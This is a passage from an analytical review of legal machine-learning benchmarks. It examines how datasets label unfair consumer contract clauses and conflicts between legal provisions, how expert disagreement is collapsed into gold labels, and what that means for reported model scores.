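| Lippi and colleagues, annotation | Contract by using, grade 2: a good argument, no ruling |
| Lippi and colleagues, detection task | Positive |
| UNFAIR-ToS in LexGLUE | "Contract by using" |
| Badhe and Tiwari | "Procedural unfair" |

Badhe and Tiwari omit the original doubt, describing items in the two unfair classes as violations and writing of classifiers that confuse "lawful" clauses with "unlawful" ones. Under their scoring, a model that answers "compliant" for Spotify's clause makes an error that counts as much as clearing a clause that excludes liability for personal injury.

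Without the grades of unfairness, a researcher can't check whether a model's mismatches fall mainly on the doubtful clauses or also on the clear ones. The first pattern would suggest differences of legal opinion, and the second would suggest that the model is bad at the task. The grades could have been kept. According to *MultiLegalPile* (2023), the multilingual benchmark LEXTREME includes a related collection of terms of service with separate tasks for the level of unfairness and the type of clause.

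### AGB-DE: disagreement about the law

*AGB-DE* (Braun and Matthes, 2024) contains 3,764 whole clauses of about three sentences each, taken from 93 German consumer contracts such as the terms of online shops, gyms and telecom providers. Five fully qualified lawyers from two consumer protection organisations labelled them. They marked a clause as potentially void, meaning that a court might refuse to enforce it, if they thought a consumer living in Germany could successfully challenge it in court. The lawyers were therefore predicting a result, while a 2 in *CLAUDETTE* requires only a good argument.

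One expert from each organisation first labelled the same small set of clauses, and they agreed on 76%. When they discussed the rest, they found that every disagreement was about how to interpret laws or court rulings, not what the clause meant. Many came from deliberately vague statutory language. The German Civil Code, for instance, voids terms that give the business "unreasonably long payment deadlines". Braun and Matthes point out that what counts as unreasonably long has changed a great deal since the 1970s, when people paid by letter and bank transfers took days. This is unusually direct evidence that vague standards cause disagreement, since both experts were experienced in the same field and worked for organisations with the same aims. A lawyer for the shops would presumably have disagreed with them more often.

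When two lawyers disagree about a clause, one of them has marked it as void, so lawyers who disagree on 24% of clauses must have marked at least 12% each as void on average. In the finished corpus, only 4.8% of clauses are marked as void. Either the first set contained unusually many doubtful clauses, or the lawyers became much less ready to mark a clause as void. Braun and Matthes do not give the size of the set or a chance-corrected score, so it's hard to tell how bad the 76% agreement was.

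To make the labels consistent, they then added agreed readings of the vague provisions to the guidelines and told the annotators to choose the more consumer-friendly reading when in doubt, for example when court rulings conflicted. This instruction resembles Article 5 of the directive, which favours the consumer if the meaning of a contract term is doubtful, but the annotators' doubts were about the law.

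After that, only one annotator labelled each clause, because of the cost. Collecting and labelling the corpus still cost about €110,000. Nobody measured agreement again, so it isn't clear how much the new guidelines helped. If they worked as intended, the labels on contested clauses reflect a policy of siding with the consumer. Braun and Matthes acknowledge this bias and the use of a single annotator per clause. The lawyers could record reasons for their labels, but they asked for these comments to stay unpublished, so other researchers can't identify the clauses where the consumer-friendly rule decided the label.

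Models did badly on the corpus. Braun and Matthes trained several on 80% of the clauses and tested them on the rest. They also made a smaller version of the corpus with fewer of the common valid clauses, and its test set had 37 void clauses among 345 items. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, was not trained on the labels.

| Model | F1, full test set | F1, reduced test set |
| --- | --- | --- |
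| German BERT, trained on the labels | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| German GPT-2, trained on the labels | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5, prompt only | 0.11 | 0.22 |

Even the best F1 score, 0.54, partly reflects the easier test set. The same BERT model scored 0.37 when Braun and Matthes ran it on the full test set.

GPT-3.5 found 34 of the 37 void clauses in the reduced set but also flagged 237 of the 308 valid ones. The prompt to imagine being a consumer protection lawyer may have encouraged it to flag so many. Braun and Matthes read its explanations and found that most of the legal points were correct but did not apply to the clause. One clause sent disputes with merchants to the courts of the seller's home town, and GPT-3.5 flagged it as a disadvantage to consumers, although it did not apply to them. For another clause, GPT-3.5 cited a rule on the cost of returning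 goods that had changed in 2014 and misread the clause, which promised that customers would pay nothing.

The experts had disagreed about the law, whereas GPT-3.5's mistakes were mostly about the contract. At least in the examples Braun and Matthes give, its mismatches with the labels are errors that no lawyer would defend. The paper does not report how many of the 237 false alarms were of this kind, so some may still be defensible readings. To tell which mismatches are errors, an expert would need the model's explanation as well as its answer.

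### Official registers and other ideas of unfairness

Researchers can take labels from official decisions instead of asking experts for an opinion. A Polish dataset of abusive clauses takes its labels from a register of prohibited standard terms published by Poland's consumer protection office. Most entries in the register result from rulings by a specialised court in Warsaw. These labels meet Lippi and colleagues' condition for certainty, which is that a competent institution has ruled. A model that labels a registered term fair therefore contradicts an official decision, not just the opinions of a few annotators.

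The label is much less reliable for fair terms. A register of prohibited terms doesn't contain the ones a court would uphold, so the fair examples have to come from somewhere else. A term may be missing from the register only because nobody has challenged it. The entries also reproduce the prohibited wording without the rest of the contract, so the context is again missing. A court that prohibited a term in one company's contract might accept the same words in a contract with a generous right to cancel.

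In *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective*, Singhal, Anish and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people, mostly engineers and managers, what makes a clause unfair in the commercial contracts they carry out. These contracts are between companies, so the consumer directive does not apply to them. Eleven people described an imbalance of rights or obligations, much as the directive does. Nine described ambiguous language, such as a duty to take "appropriate measures" to keep data secure, because a supplier who misjudges what a vague duty requires may end up in breach.

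Singhal and colleagues showed the results to three company lawyers, who accepted most of the definition but rejected ambiguity as a sign of unfairness. They said that contracts are deliberately vague so that they cover more situations and stay flexible. They thought the parties should clear up the details before the work starts, without writing them all into the contract.

The researchers kept ambiguity in their labels anyway, because they wanted the view of the people who do the work. Four of them labelled 1,200 sentences as fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair. Two annotators labelled each sentence, a third settled disagreements, and Cohen's kappa was 0.64. "Potentially unfair" meant that vague wording created a risk of breaching the contract, and "clearly unfair" meant an imbalance between the parties. The annotators labelled 322 sentences potentially unfair and 78 clearly unfair,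 so about four in five of the unfair labels depended on ambiguity, the feature the lawyers had rejected.

The grades have almost the same names as in *CLAUDETTE* but mean different things. The annotators' guidelines also treated a sentence as fair if it applied equally to both parties, and under that rule TikTok's termination clause might well count as fair. A kappa of 0.64 means these annotators shared a fairly stable idea of unfairness, but the lawyers' objection suggests that their idea differs from the legal one.

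| Dataset | Who decides | What the annotator sees | What a positive label means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *CLAUDETTE* | Legal experts following rules for each type | The contract, though the benchmark item is one sentence | The clause is clearly unfair, or someone could argue that it is |
| AGB-DE | One consumer protection lawyer | The contract, though the benchmark item is one clause | A consumer in Germany could probably challenge it successfully |
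| Polish register | A court or public authority | The term as a particular business used it | The authority prohibited the term |
| Singhal and colleagues | Two people who carry out contracts, with a third to break ties | The sentence and the text around it | The sentence is one-sided, or vague enough to be risky |

These datasets measure different things. The same change clause could be positive in *CLAUDETTE* because all change clauses are labelled positive there, negative in AGB-DE because a lawyer expects a court to uphold it, and missing from the Polish register because nobody has sued over it. Each result would be correct under that dataset's own definition. The datasets also cover different kinds of contracts in different languages, so a model's scores on two of them are weak evidence of whether it judges fairness consistently.

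### How recent papers use the labels

Researchers still treat the *CLAUDETTE* labels as ground truth, often with a simpler definition of unfairness than the directive's. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) and Lee and colleagues both use a later version of the dataset with 20,417 clauses, which the former reports came from 100 contracts. Both describe a clause as unfair if it creates an unacceptable imbalance, which they explain as harming the user's rights or minimising the provider's obligations. Read literally, that explanation would cover almost any clause that favours the provider. Both definitions omit the directive's reference to good faith and its requirement that the imbalance be significant.

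*Text to Trust* (Juttu, Singireddy and colleagues, 2025) trained BERT on a balanced set of fair and unfair sentences, reaching an F1 of 0.89. It also tested five OpenAI models by prompting them, without training them on the labels. All five found about nine in ten of the unfair sentences, but their precision was between 29% and 43%. Juttu and colleagues conclude that the models over-flag borderline cases and that prompting is not precise enough for real legal work.

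Some of the gap between BERT and the prompted models comes from differences in their test sets. Juttu and colleagues describe the sets as the same, but their figures imply different shares of unfair sentences. GPT-4o's accuracy, precision and recall are consistent with each other only if about 11% of its test sentences were unfair, and BERT's only if about half were. With 11% unfair sentences, a detector with BERT's recall and false-alarm rate would have an F1 of about 0.63, compared with 0.58 for o3-mini, the best of the prompted models.

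The claim about borderline cases is also uncertain. About seven in ten of the sentences that GPT-4o flagged were labelled "fair". Some of these flags were presumably blunders like those GPT-3.5 made on the German clauses. Other flagged sentences may have been unfair in a way that the eight types don't cover, or GPT-4o may have had a defensible reading of a clause that the annotators had graded clearly fair. The binary label doesn't distinguish these cases, and Juttu and colleagues do not report having a lawyer review them.

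Lee and colleagues searched automatically for a better prompt for Llama 3, a small open model from Meta. In each round, a model read examples in which the answer differed from the gold label, described what was wrong with the prompt and rewrote it. They note in a footnote that they merged the labels "potentially unfair" and "clearly unfair" into "unfair". A plain question about fairness gave a macro-F1 of 0.53, and the prompts found by the search gave 0.69 to 0.74, depending on how the search scored candidate prompts. LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, reached 0.85 after training on the labels.

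One of the final prompts no longer mentions fairness. It asks whether the clause might impose unilateral changes or liabilities, or compromise personal information, in a way that favours one party. This prompt works better because it is a reasonable description of what the annotators looked for. The improvement shows that the model can follow the annotators' conventions when the prompt spells them out, not that it has become better at judging fairness.

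Badhe and Tiwari's method is similar, but it produces a list of explicit rules. They gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite a policy text based on the eight categories, then had a stronger model write 11 more rules based on Gemini's errors on 480 labelled sentences. Most of the early errors were false alarms. Gemini had flagged 51.1% of the supposedly lawful clauses on liability and the scope of the service, and 17.6% of those that let either side end the contract. With the rules, it corrected 46 of its errors on 350 test sentences and made 9 new ones. Macro-F1 over the three classes rose from 0.75 to 0.86.

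The scores in these papers look comparable, but the share of unfair items in the test sets varies widely.

| Model | Training on the labels | Unfair items in the test set | F1 for "unfair" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LEGAL-BERT, *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* | Yes | about 10% | 0.80 |
| BERT, Juttu and colleagues | Yes | about 50% | 0.89 |
| o3-mini, Juttu and colleagues | No | about 11% | 0.58 |
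| GPT-4o, Juttu and colleagues | No | about 11% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Badhe and Tiwari, policy text only | No | 49% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Badhe and Tiwari, with learned rules | Through 11 rules | 49% | 0.86 |

Badhe and Tiwari see their rules as a record of how to apply a general policy to difficult cases, and suggest that lawyers review each rule before anyone uses it. This review would be useful because some of the rules may amount to legal positions that the original annotators never took. They treat termination clauses that bind both sides as lawful, and count it as an error when the model flags one. But in the data that Lee and colleagues used, TikTok's clause, which lets either side close the account, is labelled unfair.

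## How conflicts between legal provisions are labelled

For a few pairs of provisions, logic alone settles whether they conflict. If one rule tells an official to answer a request within 10 days and another forbids an answer before day 20, nobody can follow both. Most of the conflicts in legal datasets depend instead on how someone reads the two provisions and on how much freedom the higher law leaves to the lower one.

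### Kinds of conflict

The strictest kind of conflict is a logical contradiction, which *CLASH* (Abdullah As Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines for a system that searches organisations' policy documents. Two clauses contradict each other if both apply to some situation and no course of action satisfies both. For example, two clauses that give the final decision on the same request to different officials contradict each other. A leave policy for faculty doesn't contradict a stricter one for temporary staff, because no employee falls under both.

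Taken literally, this definition leaves out pairs that most people would call contradictory. If one policy sets a deadline of 30 days for a form and another sets 60, an employee who files by day 30 satisfies both. If one clause permits remote work and another prohibits it, an employee who comes to the office breaks neither. Yet As Sami and colleagues wrote test items with shifted deadlines and with permissions to do what another clause prohibits. It is reasonable to count these as contradictions, since an employee who relies on the more generous clause will break the other. But a model that applied the definition literally could answer "no contradiction" and lose points.

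A lower provision can also breach a higher one even when people can obey both. For example, a regional law allows beach kiosks that a national statute seems to forbid. Whether this is a breach depends on what the higher law allows the lower one to do, and the texts may not make that clear.

It can be hard to tell whether two provisions conflict when they attach different conditions or sanctions to the same conduct. Suppose a national law requires street traders to carry insurance, and a city also requires them to take a training course. A trader can do both, but the city's requirement still conflicts with the national law if the national list of conditions is complete rather than a minimum. Or suppose the national law fines unlicensed trading up to €500 and the city up to €1,000. A fine of €400 respects both limits, but a lawyer still has to decide whether the national maximum binds the city.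 Legislatures often don't settle these questions in the text, so two competent lawyers can disagree about whether the provisions conflict.

### The three priority maxims

Lawyers have three traditional maxims for deciding which of two conflicting provisions prevails. The higher law prevails over the lower (*lex superior*), the later over the earlier (*lex posterior*), and the more specific over the more general (*lex specialis*). *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a review of software that checks whether companies follow the rules, describes the matching relations between rules, in which one outranks the other, is newer than the other, or is an exception to it. Such software can apply *lex superior* mechanically by keeping the rule from the higher authority and discarding the other.

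The maxims complicate labelling because a pair that a maxim resolves may or may not count as a conflict. Many lawyers would say that a general ban and a specific exception do not conflict, since the exception only limits the ban. When a later statute replaces an earlier one, only the later one still applies. A dataset builder has to decide whether to label a pair as a conflict whenever the texts clash, or only if they still clash after applying the maxims.

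The maxims can also lead to different results. Suppose a 1995 statute admits guide dogs to all premises open to the public, and a 2015 hygiene statute bans animals from rooms where food is served. The ban is later, but it is hard to say which statute is more specific, because the 1995 statute is narrower about the animal and the 2015 statute is narrower about the place. Under a further maxim, a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one, but this only helps if lawyers agree on which law is general. If the guide dog rule were regional and the hygiene rule national, the hygiene rule would normally prevail because of its higher rank, provided the national legislature had power over the subject.

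A court can often avoid the choice by reading one provision narrowly. It might hold that "animals" in the hygiene statute means pets and livestock, not working dogs. Courts in many countries prefer a reading that lets both provisions stand, because they assume that legislatures do not mean to contradict each other or the constitution. Such a ruling makes the two statutes compatible without changing the text of either.

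### One pair, several readings

The label on the kiosk pair depends on how a lawyer reads the national ban on building within 300 metres of the shore and the regional permission for kiosks that are taken down each winter.

| Reading | Consequence | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Building" covers any structure | The region permits what the state forbids | Conflict |
| "Building" covers only permanent works | The ban doesn't reach kiosks that come down each winter | No conflict |
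| The regional law applies only where the state allows building | The region permits nothing that the state forbids | No conflict |

The reading in the last row is strained, because few beach kiosks stand more than 300 metres from the shore, so the regional law would have almost no effect. The other two readings are reasonable. The state's lawyer could argue that the ban protects the view and the dunes in summer too. The region's lawyer could reply that the state wanted to stop concrete buildings on the coast, and that a wooden hut removed every October doesn't threaten it.

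In Italy, the case could also depend on whether the kiosk law is about landscape or tourism, because the constitution gives the state exclusive power over environmental protection and leaves tourism to the regions. Neither text has to mention the constitution for this to matter. One ruling used in *Clash-of-Leges* concerned a law that allowed construction on protected stretches of coast. According to the dataset's summary, the problem was that piecemeal building would use up the coast and hamper landscape planning, which comparing definitions of "building" would not reveal.

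### Clash-of-Leges

Italiani and colleagues took their labels from rulings of the Italian Constitutional Court. One legal expert read the rulings and recorded which provisions the Court had found to conflict. The researchers used only one annotator because they considered this task "largely objective". The Court uses standard wording when it finds a conflict, so the expert could recognise the pairs immediately.

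This fairly describes the expert's task, which was to find and record the Court's decision on whether the provisions conflict. A second annotator would have caught copying errors but would not have shown how often other constitutional lawyers would have reached the same result as the Court.

The labels for non-conflicting pairs are harder to interpret. Italiani and colleagues took these pairs from claims that the Court had held to be unfounded, so the two articles are at least plausibly related. Articles paired at random would have been too easy for a model to classify. But the Court may have held a claim unfounded because the provisions are plainly compatible, or because the challenger relied on a bad argument when a better one existed.

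In other cases the Court upholds the challenged provision only on a particular reading, using a standard formula that declares the question unfounded "in the sense set out in the reasons". Typically a judge in an ordinary court has read a law in a way that would breach the constitution, and the Constitutional Court replies that the law can be read another way that avoids the breach. Italiani and colleagues do not say whether they excluded such rulings. If some are among the negatives, NO is the correct answer to those pairs only on the Court's reading, which appears in neither text, and a model that answers YES may have read the law as the referring judge did. Because the formula is standard, a researcher could find these rulings with a text search and report the scores with and without them.

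The label can also depend on the date of the ruling. In ruling 64 of 1961, the Court upheld an article of the penal code that punished a wife's adultery but not a husband's. In ruling 126 of 1968, it struck the article down as contrary to the equality of spouses. The wording of the penal code and the constitution was the same in both years, so the same pair of texts would be labelled NO if taken from the earlier ruling and YES if taken from the later one.

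Italiani and colleagues tested the models on 127 pairs. The models' precision and recall fit a test set with 80 conflicts and 47 non-conflicts, so the number of conflicts each model found can be calculated. GPT-4o (a version from November 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) received only a prompt that told them to act as an expert judge of the Court. The other three are small open models from 2024 that Italiani and colleagues trained on 1,010 labelled pairs.

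| Model | Conflicts found in Italian (of 80) | False alarms in Italian (of 47) | F1, Italian | F1, English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 52 | 10 | 73.2 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 42 | 7 | 65.1 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B, trained | 26 | 8 | 45.6 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 33 | 4 | 56.4 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompt only | 30 | 2 | 53.6 | 63.5 |
| Answering YES every time | 80 | 47 | 77.3 | 77.3 |

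On the Italian pairs, no model had a higher F1 than a program that always answers YES, and in English only two did, by two points or less. F1 is a poor measure here because most of the pairs conflict. Llama's accuracy on the Italian pairs was about 70%, compared with 63% for the program that always answers YES and 60% for GPT-4o.

GPT-4o answered YES for only 37 pairs, so its precision was high and its recall low. The models did better on conflicts with a state law than on conflicts with an article of the constitution. Italiani and colleagues suggest that the cause of a constitutional conflict is often not stated in either text, which may explain some of the missed conflicts.

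Two examples show how much can be missing. In one, a region calculated the fee for hydroelectric plants above 220 kilowatts using a measure other than "average nominal power". Whether it could do so depended on how the constitution divides authority over energy between the state and the regions. In the other, a law made it easy to settle disputes over seaside concession fees owed to the state, but not those owed to other public bodies. The Court found that this breached the principle of equality. A model needs information about how the Court has applied that principle, because the word "equality" rules out very little by itself. The dataset includes the Court's reasons for only 252 of the 632 conflicts, so for the rest it doesn't show why the answer is YES.

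The trained models had seen a thousand examples of what the Court strikes down and how often, while GPT-4o had no reason to expect that most pairs would be conflicts. A lawyer who knows that courts generally presume laws to be valid might also answer NO when the texts show no clear clash. GPT-4o's recall of 41% therefore reflects missing context and caution as well as gaps in legal knowledge, in unknown proportions. The result is also about two years old, so it is a poor guide to current models.

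The English scores depend on Google Translate as well. Two bilingual annotators with legal expertise rated the translations from 1 to 5. They gave the article pairs an average of 4.24 for preserving the meaning and 3.49 for legal precision, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38 between them. Italiani and colleagues report no other agreement figure for human annotators, so they give none for the conflicts.

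### LCR-CN

Reviewers in China's central filing system check thousands of lower-ranking provisions a year by hand against higher-ranking laws. LCR-CN, a Chinese dataset from 2026, turns this review into a benchmark. *TypedCSIP* (Liu and Tan, 2026) describes the dataset and uses it to test a new training method. Each item pairs a higher-ranking provision with a lower-ranking one, and the model must choose one of five labels: responsibility conflict, condition conflict, sanction conflict, definition conflict or no conflict.

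For every conflicting pair, a legal expert also rewrote the subordinate provision, changing as little as possible to remove the conflict. If the expert deletes the city's training course from the street traders' rule, a reader can see which words the expert objected to and that the expert took the national list of conditions to be complete, which a label alone would not show. But each provision has only one correction, so it isn't clear whether another expert would have left the course in.

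| Label | All pairs | Test pairs | Test pairs whose higher law and correction also occur in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | 2,310 | 229 | 192 |
| Condition | 1,646 | 164 | 121 |
| Sanction | 1,336 | 133 | 116 |
| Definition | 477 | 48 | 23 |
| No conflict | 1,159 | 122 | None, as there is no correction |
| Total | 6,928 | 696 | 452 |

The labels are mutually exclusive, so a provision with more than one fault still gets only one label. If a city rule doubles a fine and also applies it to people whom the national law exempts, it differs from that law in both sanction and conditions, but only one answer can be correct. Liu and Tan note that the decisive evidence is often a short passage in a long pair of texts, and that changing a few words can move a conflict from one type to another. A model that chooses "condition" when the gold label is "sanction" may have found a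 real conflict and still be marked wrong.

Five in six pairs in the dataset are conflicts. The share is presumably much lower among the provisions that reach Chinese reviewers, so a model trained on this dataset could raise far too many false alarms in real use.

The training and test data also overlap heavily. Only five pairs of provisions appear in both sets, but many local rules break the same national provision in similar ways, and experts tend to correct them to the same text. As a result, 452 of the 696 test items share both their higher law and their corrected text with a training item. All 452 are conflicts, and they make up 79% of the conflicting test pairs. The models don't see the corrections at test time, but a model that has learned that local rules under a certain national provision usually get the sanction wrong can give that answer without comparing the texts.

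Liu and Tan use the corrections in training. Their model first learns to detect the right type of conflict in the original provision and no conflict in the corrected one, and then learns the five labels. They registered their analysis plan before running the experiment and repeated the training 18 times with different random seeds. The average macro-F1 was 84.5, compared with 83.5 for the same kind of model trained without the corrections. On the 244 test items without the overlap, the average gain was 3.1 points, which is evidence that the improvement does not come from memorised corrections. The overlap may still have raised the baseline's score.

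A one-point gain is small compared with the uncertainty around it. When Liu and Tan resampled the test items, the plausible range for the gain was −0.4 to 2.3 points. Uncertainty about the labels would add to this by an unknown amount. Liu and Tan ask the dataset's creators and other researchers to add figures for agreement between annotators, which suggests that the released data have none.

### Conflicts written for the test

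Researchers who can't find enough real conflicts can write their own. According to a 2024 review by Schumann and Marx Gómez, cited by As Sami and colleagues, 87% of the conflict cases in 46 studies of regulatory texts were synthetic. The main advantage of synthetic conflicts is that the researcher already knows the answer. For example, a researcher who changes "30 days" to "60 days" in one clause of a contract knows without a court ruling that the clauses differ.

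*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to insert flaws into real US contracts, producing more than 7,500 altered documents. Some flaws contradict another part of the contract, and others contradict a law. Each group covers five types: ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terms, structural flaws and direct inconsistency. A Gemini model then checked each flaw against the relevant law or clauses and discarded the weak ones.

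One legal expert confirmed that the types of flaw were relevant to practice, but the three people who then judged whether a sample of the flaws were meaningful contradictions were experts in language technology, not law. They approved 98.58%, and Cohen's kappa for each pair of them was between 0.97 and 0.99. With so high an approval rate, a kappa of 0.97 means that two reviewers disagreed on fewer than one flaw in a thousand. Lawyers agreed far less on the contested questions in earlier sections, so these reviewers were probably confirming that an edit had been made and made a difference. The sample size is unclear because Roy Choudhury and colleagues describe it as 25% of the data but also as 13,275 flaws, which is more than half of the 23,955 they list.

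Not every planted flaw is a legal conflict. An inserted ambiguity may be bad drafting, or it may be deliberate, since the company lawyers who reviewed Singhal and colleagues' definition pointed out that ambiguity can be a way to stay flexible. The unaltered contracts serve as the clean examples, but a real contract may contain mistakes that its own lawyers missed, and a model that points one out is counted as raising a false alarm.

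This matters for the results because the models flagged many documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, found more than 90% of the altered documents in the larger of the two contract collections, but its precision was only about 49%. These figures imply that about half of the documents were unaltered, so the model flagged almost every document and did slightly worse than a program that flags all of them. Most of its flags on unaltered contracts were presumably mistakes, but a lawyer would have to review a sample to establish how many were not.

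Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) generated both the documents and the conflicts in *LegalWiz*. The 50 documents concern an invented aerospace company, and a language model inserted contradictions within a document or between two documents. Human reviewers rated the documents 4.2 out of 5 for fluency but 3.5 for legitimacy, since some lacked the authority of real legal texts. The reviewers noticed the planted contradictions in only 43% of cases.

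Annotators agreed much more easily once they had the two passages side by side, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 for contradictions within a document and 0.83 for contradictions between documents. Finding a conflict in a long text is therefore hard in a different way from judging a pair, and these kappas measure agreement only on the judging.

Some of these judgements are open to argument. In one pair, one clause requires a vendor to return or destroy all confidential documents when the contract ends, and the other authorises the vendor to disclose confidential information as soon as it ends. The annotators labelled this a contradiction. One lawyer could agree, because disclosure would defeat the purpose of returning the documents. Another could reply that the vendor can satisfy both clauses by returning everything and disclosing nothing. The annotators applied a stricter test for contradiction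 to a different pair, in which one clause sends case summaries to the other side automatically on submission and the other requires two people to approve them before submission. They labelled this "no contradiction", presumably because approval comes before distribution. The automatic detector that Mantravadi and colleagues tested had flagged this pair.

*LegalWiz* also has a type of contradiction called specificity, in which one statement is more general or narrower than the other. Its example pairs a rule that "applies globally" with one that "applies only to APAC", the Asia-Pacific region. These statements contradict each other if both describe the scope of the same rule. But it is ordinary to have a global rule and a special rule for one region, and *lex specialis* exists to deal with such cases. Specificity accounts for 20 of the 104 contradictions that Mantravadi and colleagues counted,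 so how exceptions are treated could noticeably change a model's score.

*CLASH* uses real personnel policies from a local government body and the University of South Florida, but As Sami and colleagues wrote the conflicts themselves, adding a conflicting clause for each of 150 clauses. Their system first searches for suspicious pairs, then shows a language model each pair with the five clauses before and after each clause. This surrounding text reduced false alarms from 29 to 5 in one comparison. Policies often state a rule in one clause and its exception in the next, so a clause that seems to contradict another may be harmless in context. *Clash-of-Leges* and LCR-CN give the model no surrounding text.

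The system also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's regulations and two in US federal personnel policies. Sami and colleagues confirmed them by checking the original documents. The federal collection has 2,449 clauses, or about three million possible pairs, and the system found only two contradictions there. There may be more, because the researchers kept only the candidates that several models agreed on, and without gold labels nobody can count the misses. But real conflicts seem to be rare in documents of this kind, so a test in which half the items conflict gives little idea of how many false alarms a lawyer would have to read through to find a real conflict.

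### Two regulators and no hierarchy

Researchers can also compare real rules that nobody has litigated. *RegDivergence-101* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pairs 101 requirements for new medicines from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) position on the same point. Neither agency outranks the other, so the priority maxims do not apply. A company selling a drug in both markets has to satisfy both agencies.

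The labels are "agree" (42 pairs), "diverge" (38) and "silent" (21), which means that one agency regulates something the other does not address. Requirements diverge if they set different thresholds or timelines, or if one is mandatory and the other only a recommendation. This definition is much broader than logical contradiction. For gene therapies, the FDA recommends following patients for 15 years, while the EMA decides the period case by case. Wu and colleagues treat this as a difference in thresholds, although a company that plans for 15 years might well satisfy both agencies. In one program they tested, a language model summarised each requirement by its subject, strength, content and conditions, then compared the two summaries. The model summarised both requirements as recommendations, and the program labelled the pair "agree". When the same model read the full texts, it identified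 the difference in thresholds.

Wu and colleagues excluded pairs in which one text was more general than the other, such as general statistical principles and a detailed analysis plan, so that annotators wouldn't mistake a difference in detail for a difference in substance. *LegalWiz* treats a difference in generality as a type of contradiction, so the two benchmarks could have opposite labels for the same pair.

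Two people labelled all 101 pairs, following different instructions. Wu applied the definitions of the three labels, while Zhou asked what each requirement would oblige a drug company to do. They agreed on about 90% of the pairs. Cohen's kappa was 0.85 overall, 0.98 for recognising silence and around 0.8 for telling agreement from divergence. This is high agreement for people using different framings, which suggests that most of the labels do not depend on the exact wording of the instructions.

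However, neither annotator has formal credentials in drug regulation. Both work on AI products for the pharmaceutical industry. For 59 of the pairs, experts had already matched the requirements by topic in published comparisons, which reduces the risk of comparing unrelated rules. But two annotators with similar backgrounds may share assumptions that a regulatory lawyer would reject, and errors they both make would not lower kappa.

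Wu and Zhou disagreed on ten pairs. The wording of the published comparisons settled six. Wu and colleagues judged the other four borderline and kept Wu's original labels. They explained their reasons in a reply to the paper's reviewers, but the released files do not mark the four pairs as disputed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, matched the gold label on 85 of the 101 pairs, or 84%. If Wu and colleagues had used Zhou's labels for those four pairs, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 80% to 88%.

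## How expert disagreement is reduced to one label

Wu and colleagues kept Wu's labels for the four borderline pairs, reducing two opinions on each pair to one gold label. Most legal datasets require a similar step. Researchers have six main ways of doing this, each based on an assumption that they seldom state.

| Method | What it assumes | What it discards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One expert labels each item | Other experts would give the same label | The second opinion, which nobody asks for |
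| Majority vote | The minority is mistaken | The minority's answer and the size of the majority |
| A senior lawyer decides (adjudication) | The senior lawyer corrects errors and doesn't choose between good answers | The rejected answer |
| Discussion and tighter guidelines | Unclear instructions caused the disagreement | Readings that the new guidelines exclude |
| Dropping disputed items | The remaining items represent the whole task | The items that divide experts |
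| Adopting an official decision | The decision is the right answer | Dissenting votes, and whatever an appeal might have changed |

### What researchers report

Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, reviewed how legal machine-learning datasets handle disagreement between annotators. None of the datasets kept any trace of it. Their publications often gave little information about how the initial labels were turned into the final gold labels, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the labelling was.

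In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, van Dijck and colleagues give the average agreement scores from the 29 publications that Braun examined: 0.76 for Cohen's kappa, 0.675 for Fleiss' kappa (a version for three or more annotators) and 0.677 for Krippendorff's alpha. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, 0.80 is reliable and 0.67 is enough only for tentative conclusions. The average alpha is barely above the lower threshold, and no alpha in the review exceeded 0.78. These averages probably overstate agreement in the field, since they can include only studies that had more than one annotator and measured agreement.

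Van Dijck and colleagues found similar gaps in earlier studies that sort legal norms into types such as obligations and permissions. In one study, a single expert classified every sentence. In another, five law students each labelled a share of the contracts and a paralegal corrected their labels. In a third, two legal experts labelled the data and another expert decided when they disagreed. Two studies relied on a dataset for which van Dijck and colleagues could find no details of the annotators.

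Braun's recommendations are meant to be easy to follow. Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) applied them to 272 decisions of Czechia's two supreme courts in *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*. At least two annotators labelled each decision independently. Koref and colleagues measured their agreement, had an arbiter resolve every disagreement, described the process, and published all the annotators' labels alongside the final ones. Braun also suggests using the disagreement when training models, for example by combining several models into one system.

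Publishing the individual labels is the easiest of these steps, because the researchers already have them. It also lets others combine the labels differently.

### One expert or a vote

Italiani and colleagues relied on one expert to read the Italian rulings, and Braun and Matthes had only one lawyer per clause after their first batch. Using a single expert saves a lot of money, but van Dijck and colleagues warn that a model trained on one expert's labels may reproduce only what that expert would do.

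When Van Dijck and colleagues had law students label 20 provisions a second time, the students largely repeated their own earlier labels for rights, with Cohen's kappas of 0.62, 1.00 and 1.00. Yet agreement between the students on rights was only 0.50 on the first pass. Van Dijck and colleagues suggest that the students had different ideas of what a right is. The 20 provisions contained very few rights, so the perfect scores rest on one to three labels per student. But if the pattern is real, a dataset labelled by any one of the students would look reliable and still reflect that student's personal view.

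A majority vote brings in more opinions, but the result can depend on who happens to be on the panel. Suppose 60% of consumer lawyers would call a certain clause unfair. The probability that at least two of three randomly chosen lawyers call it unfair is

3 × 0.6² − 2 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.65

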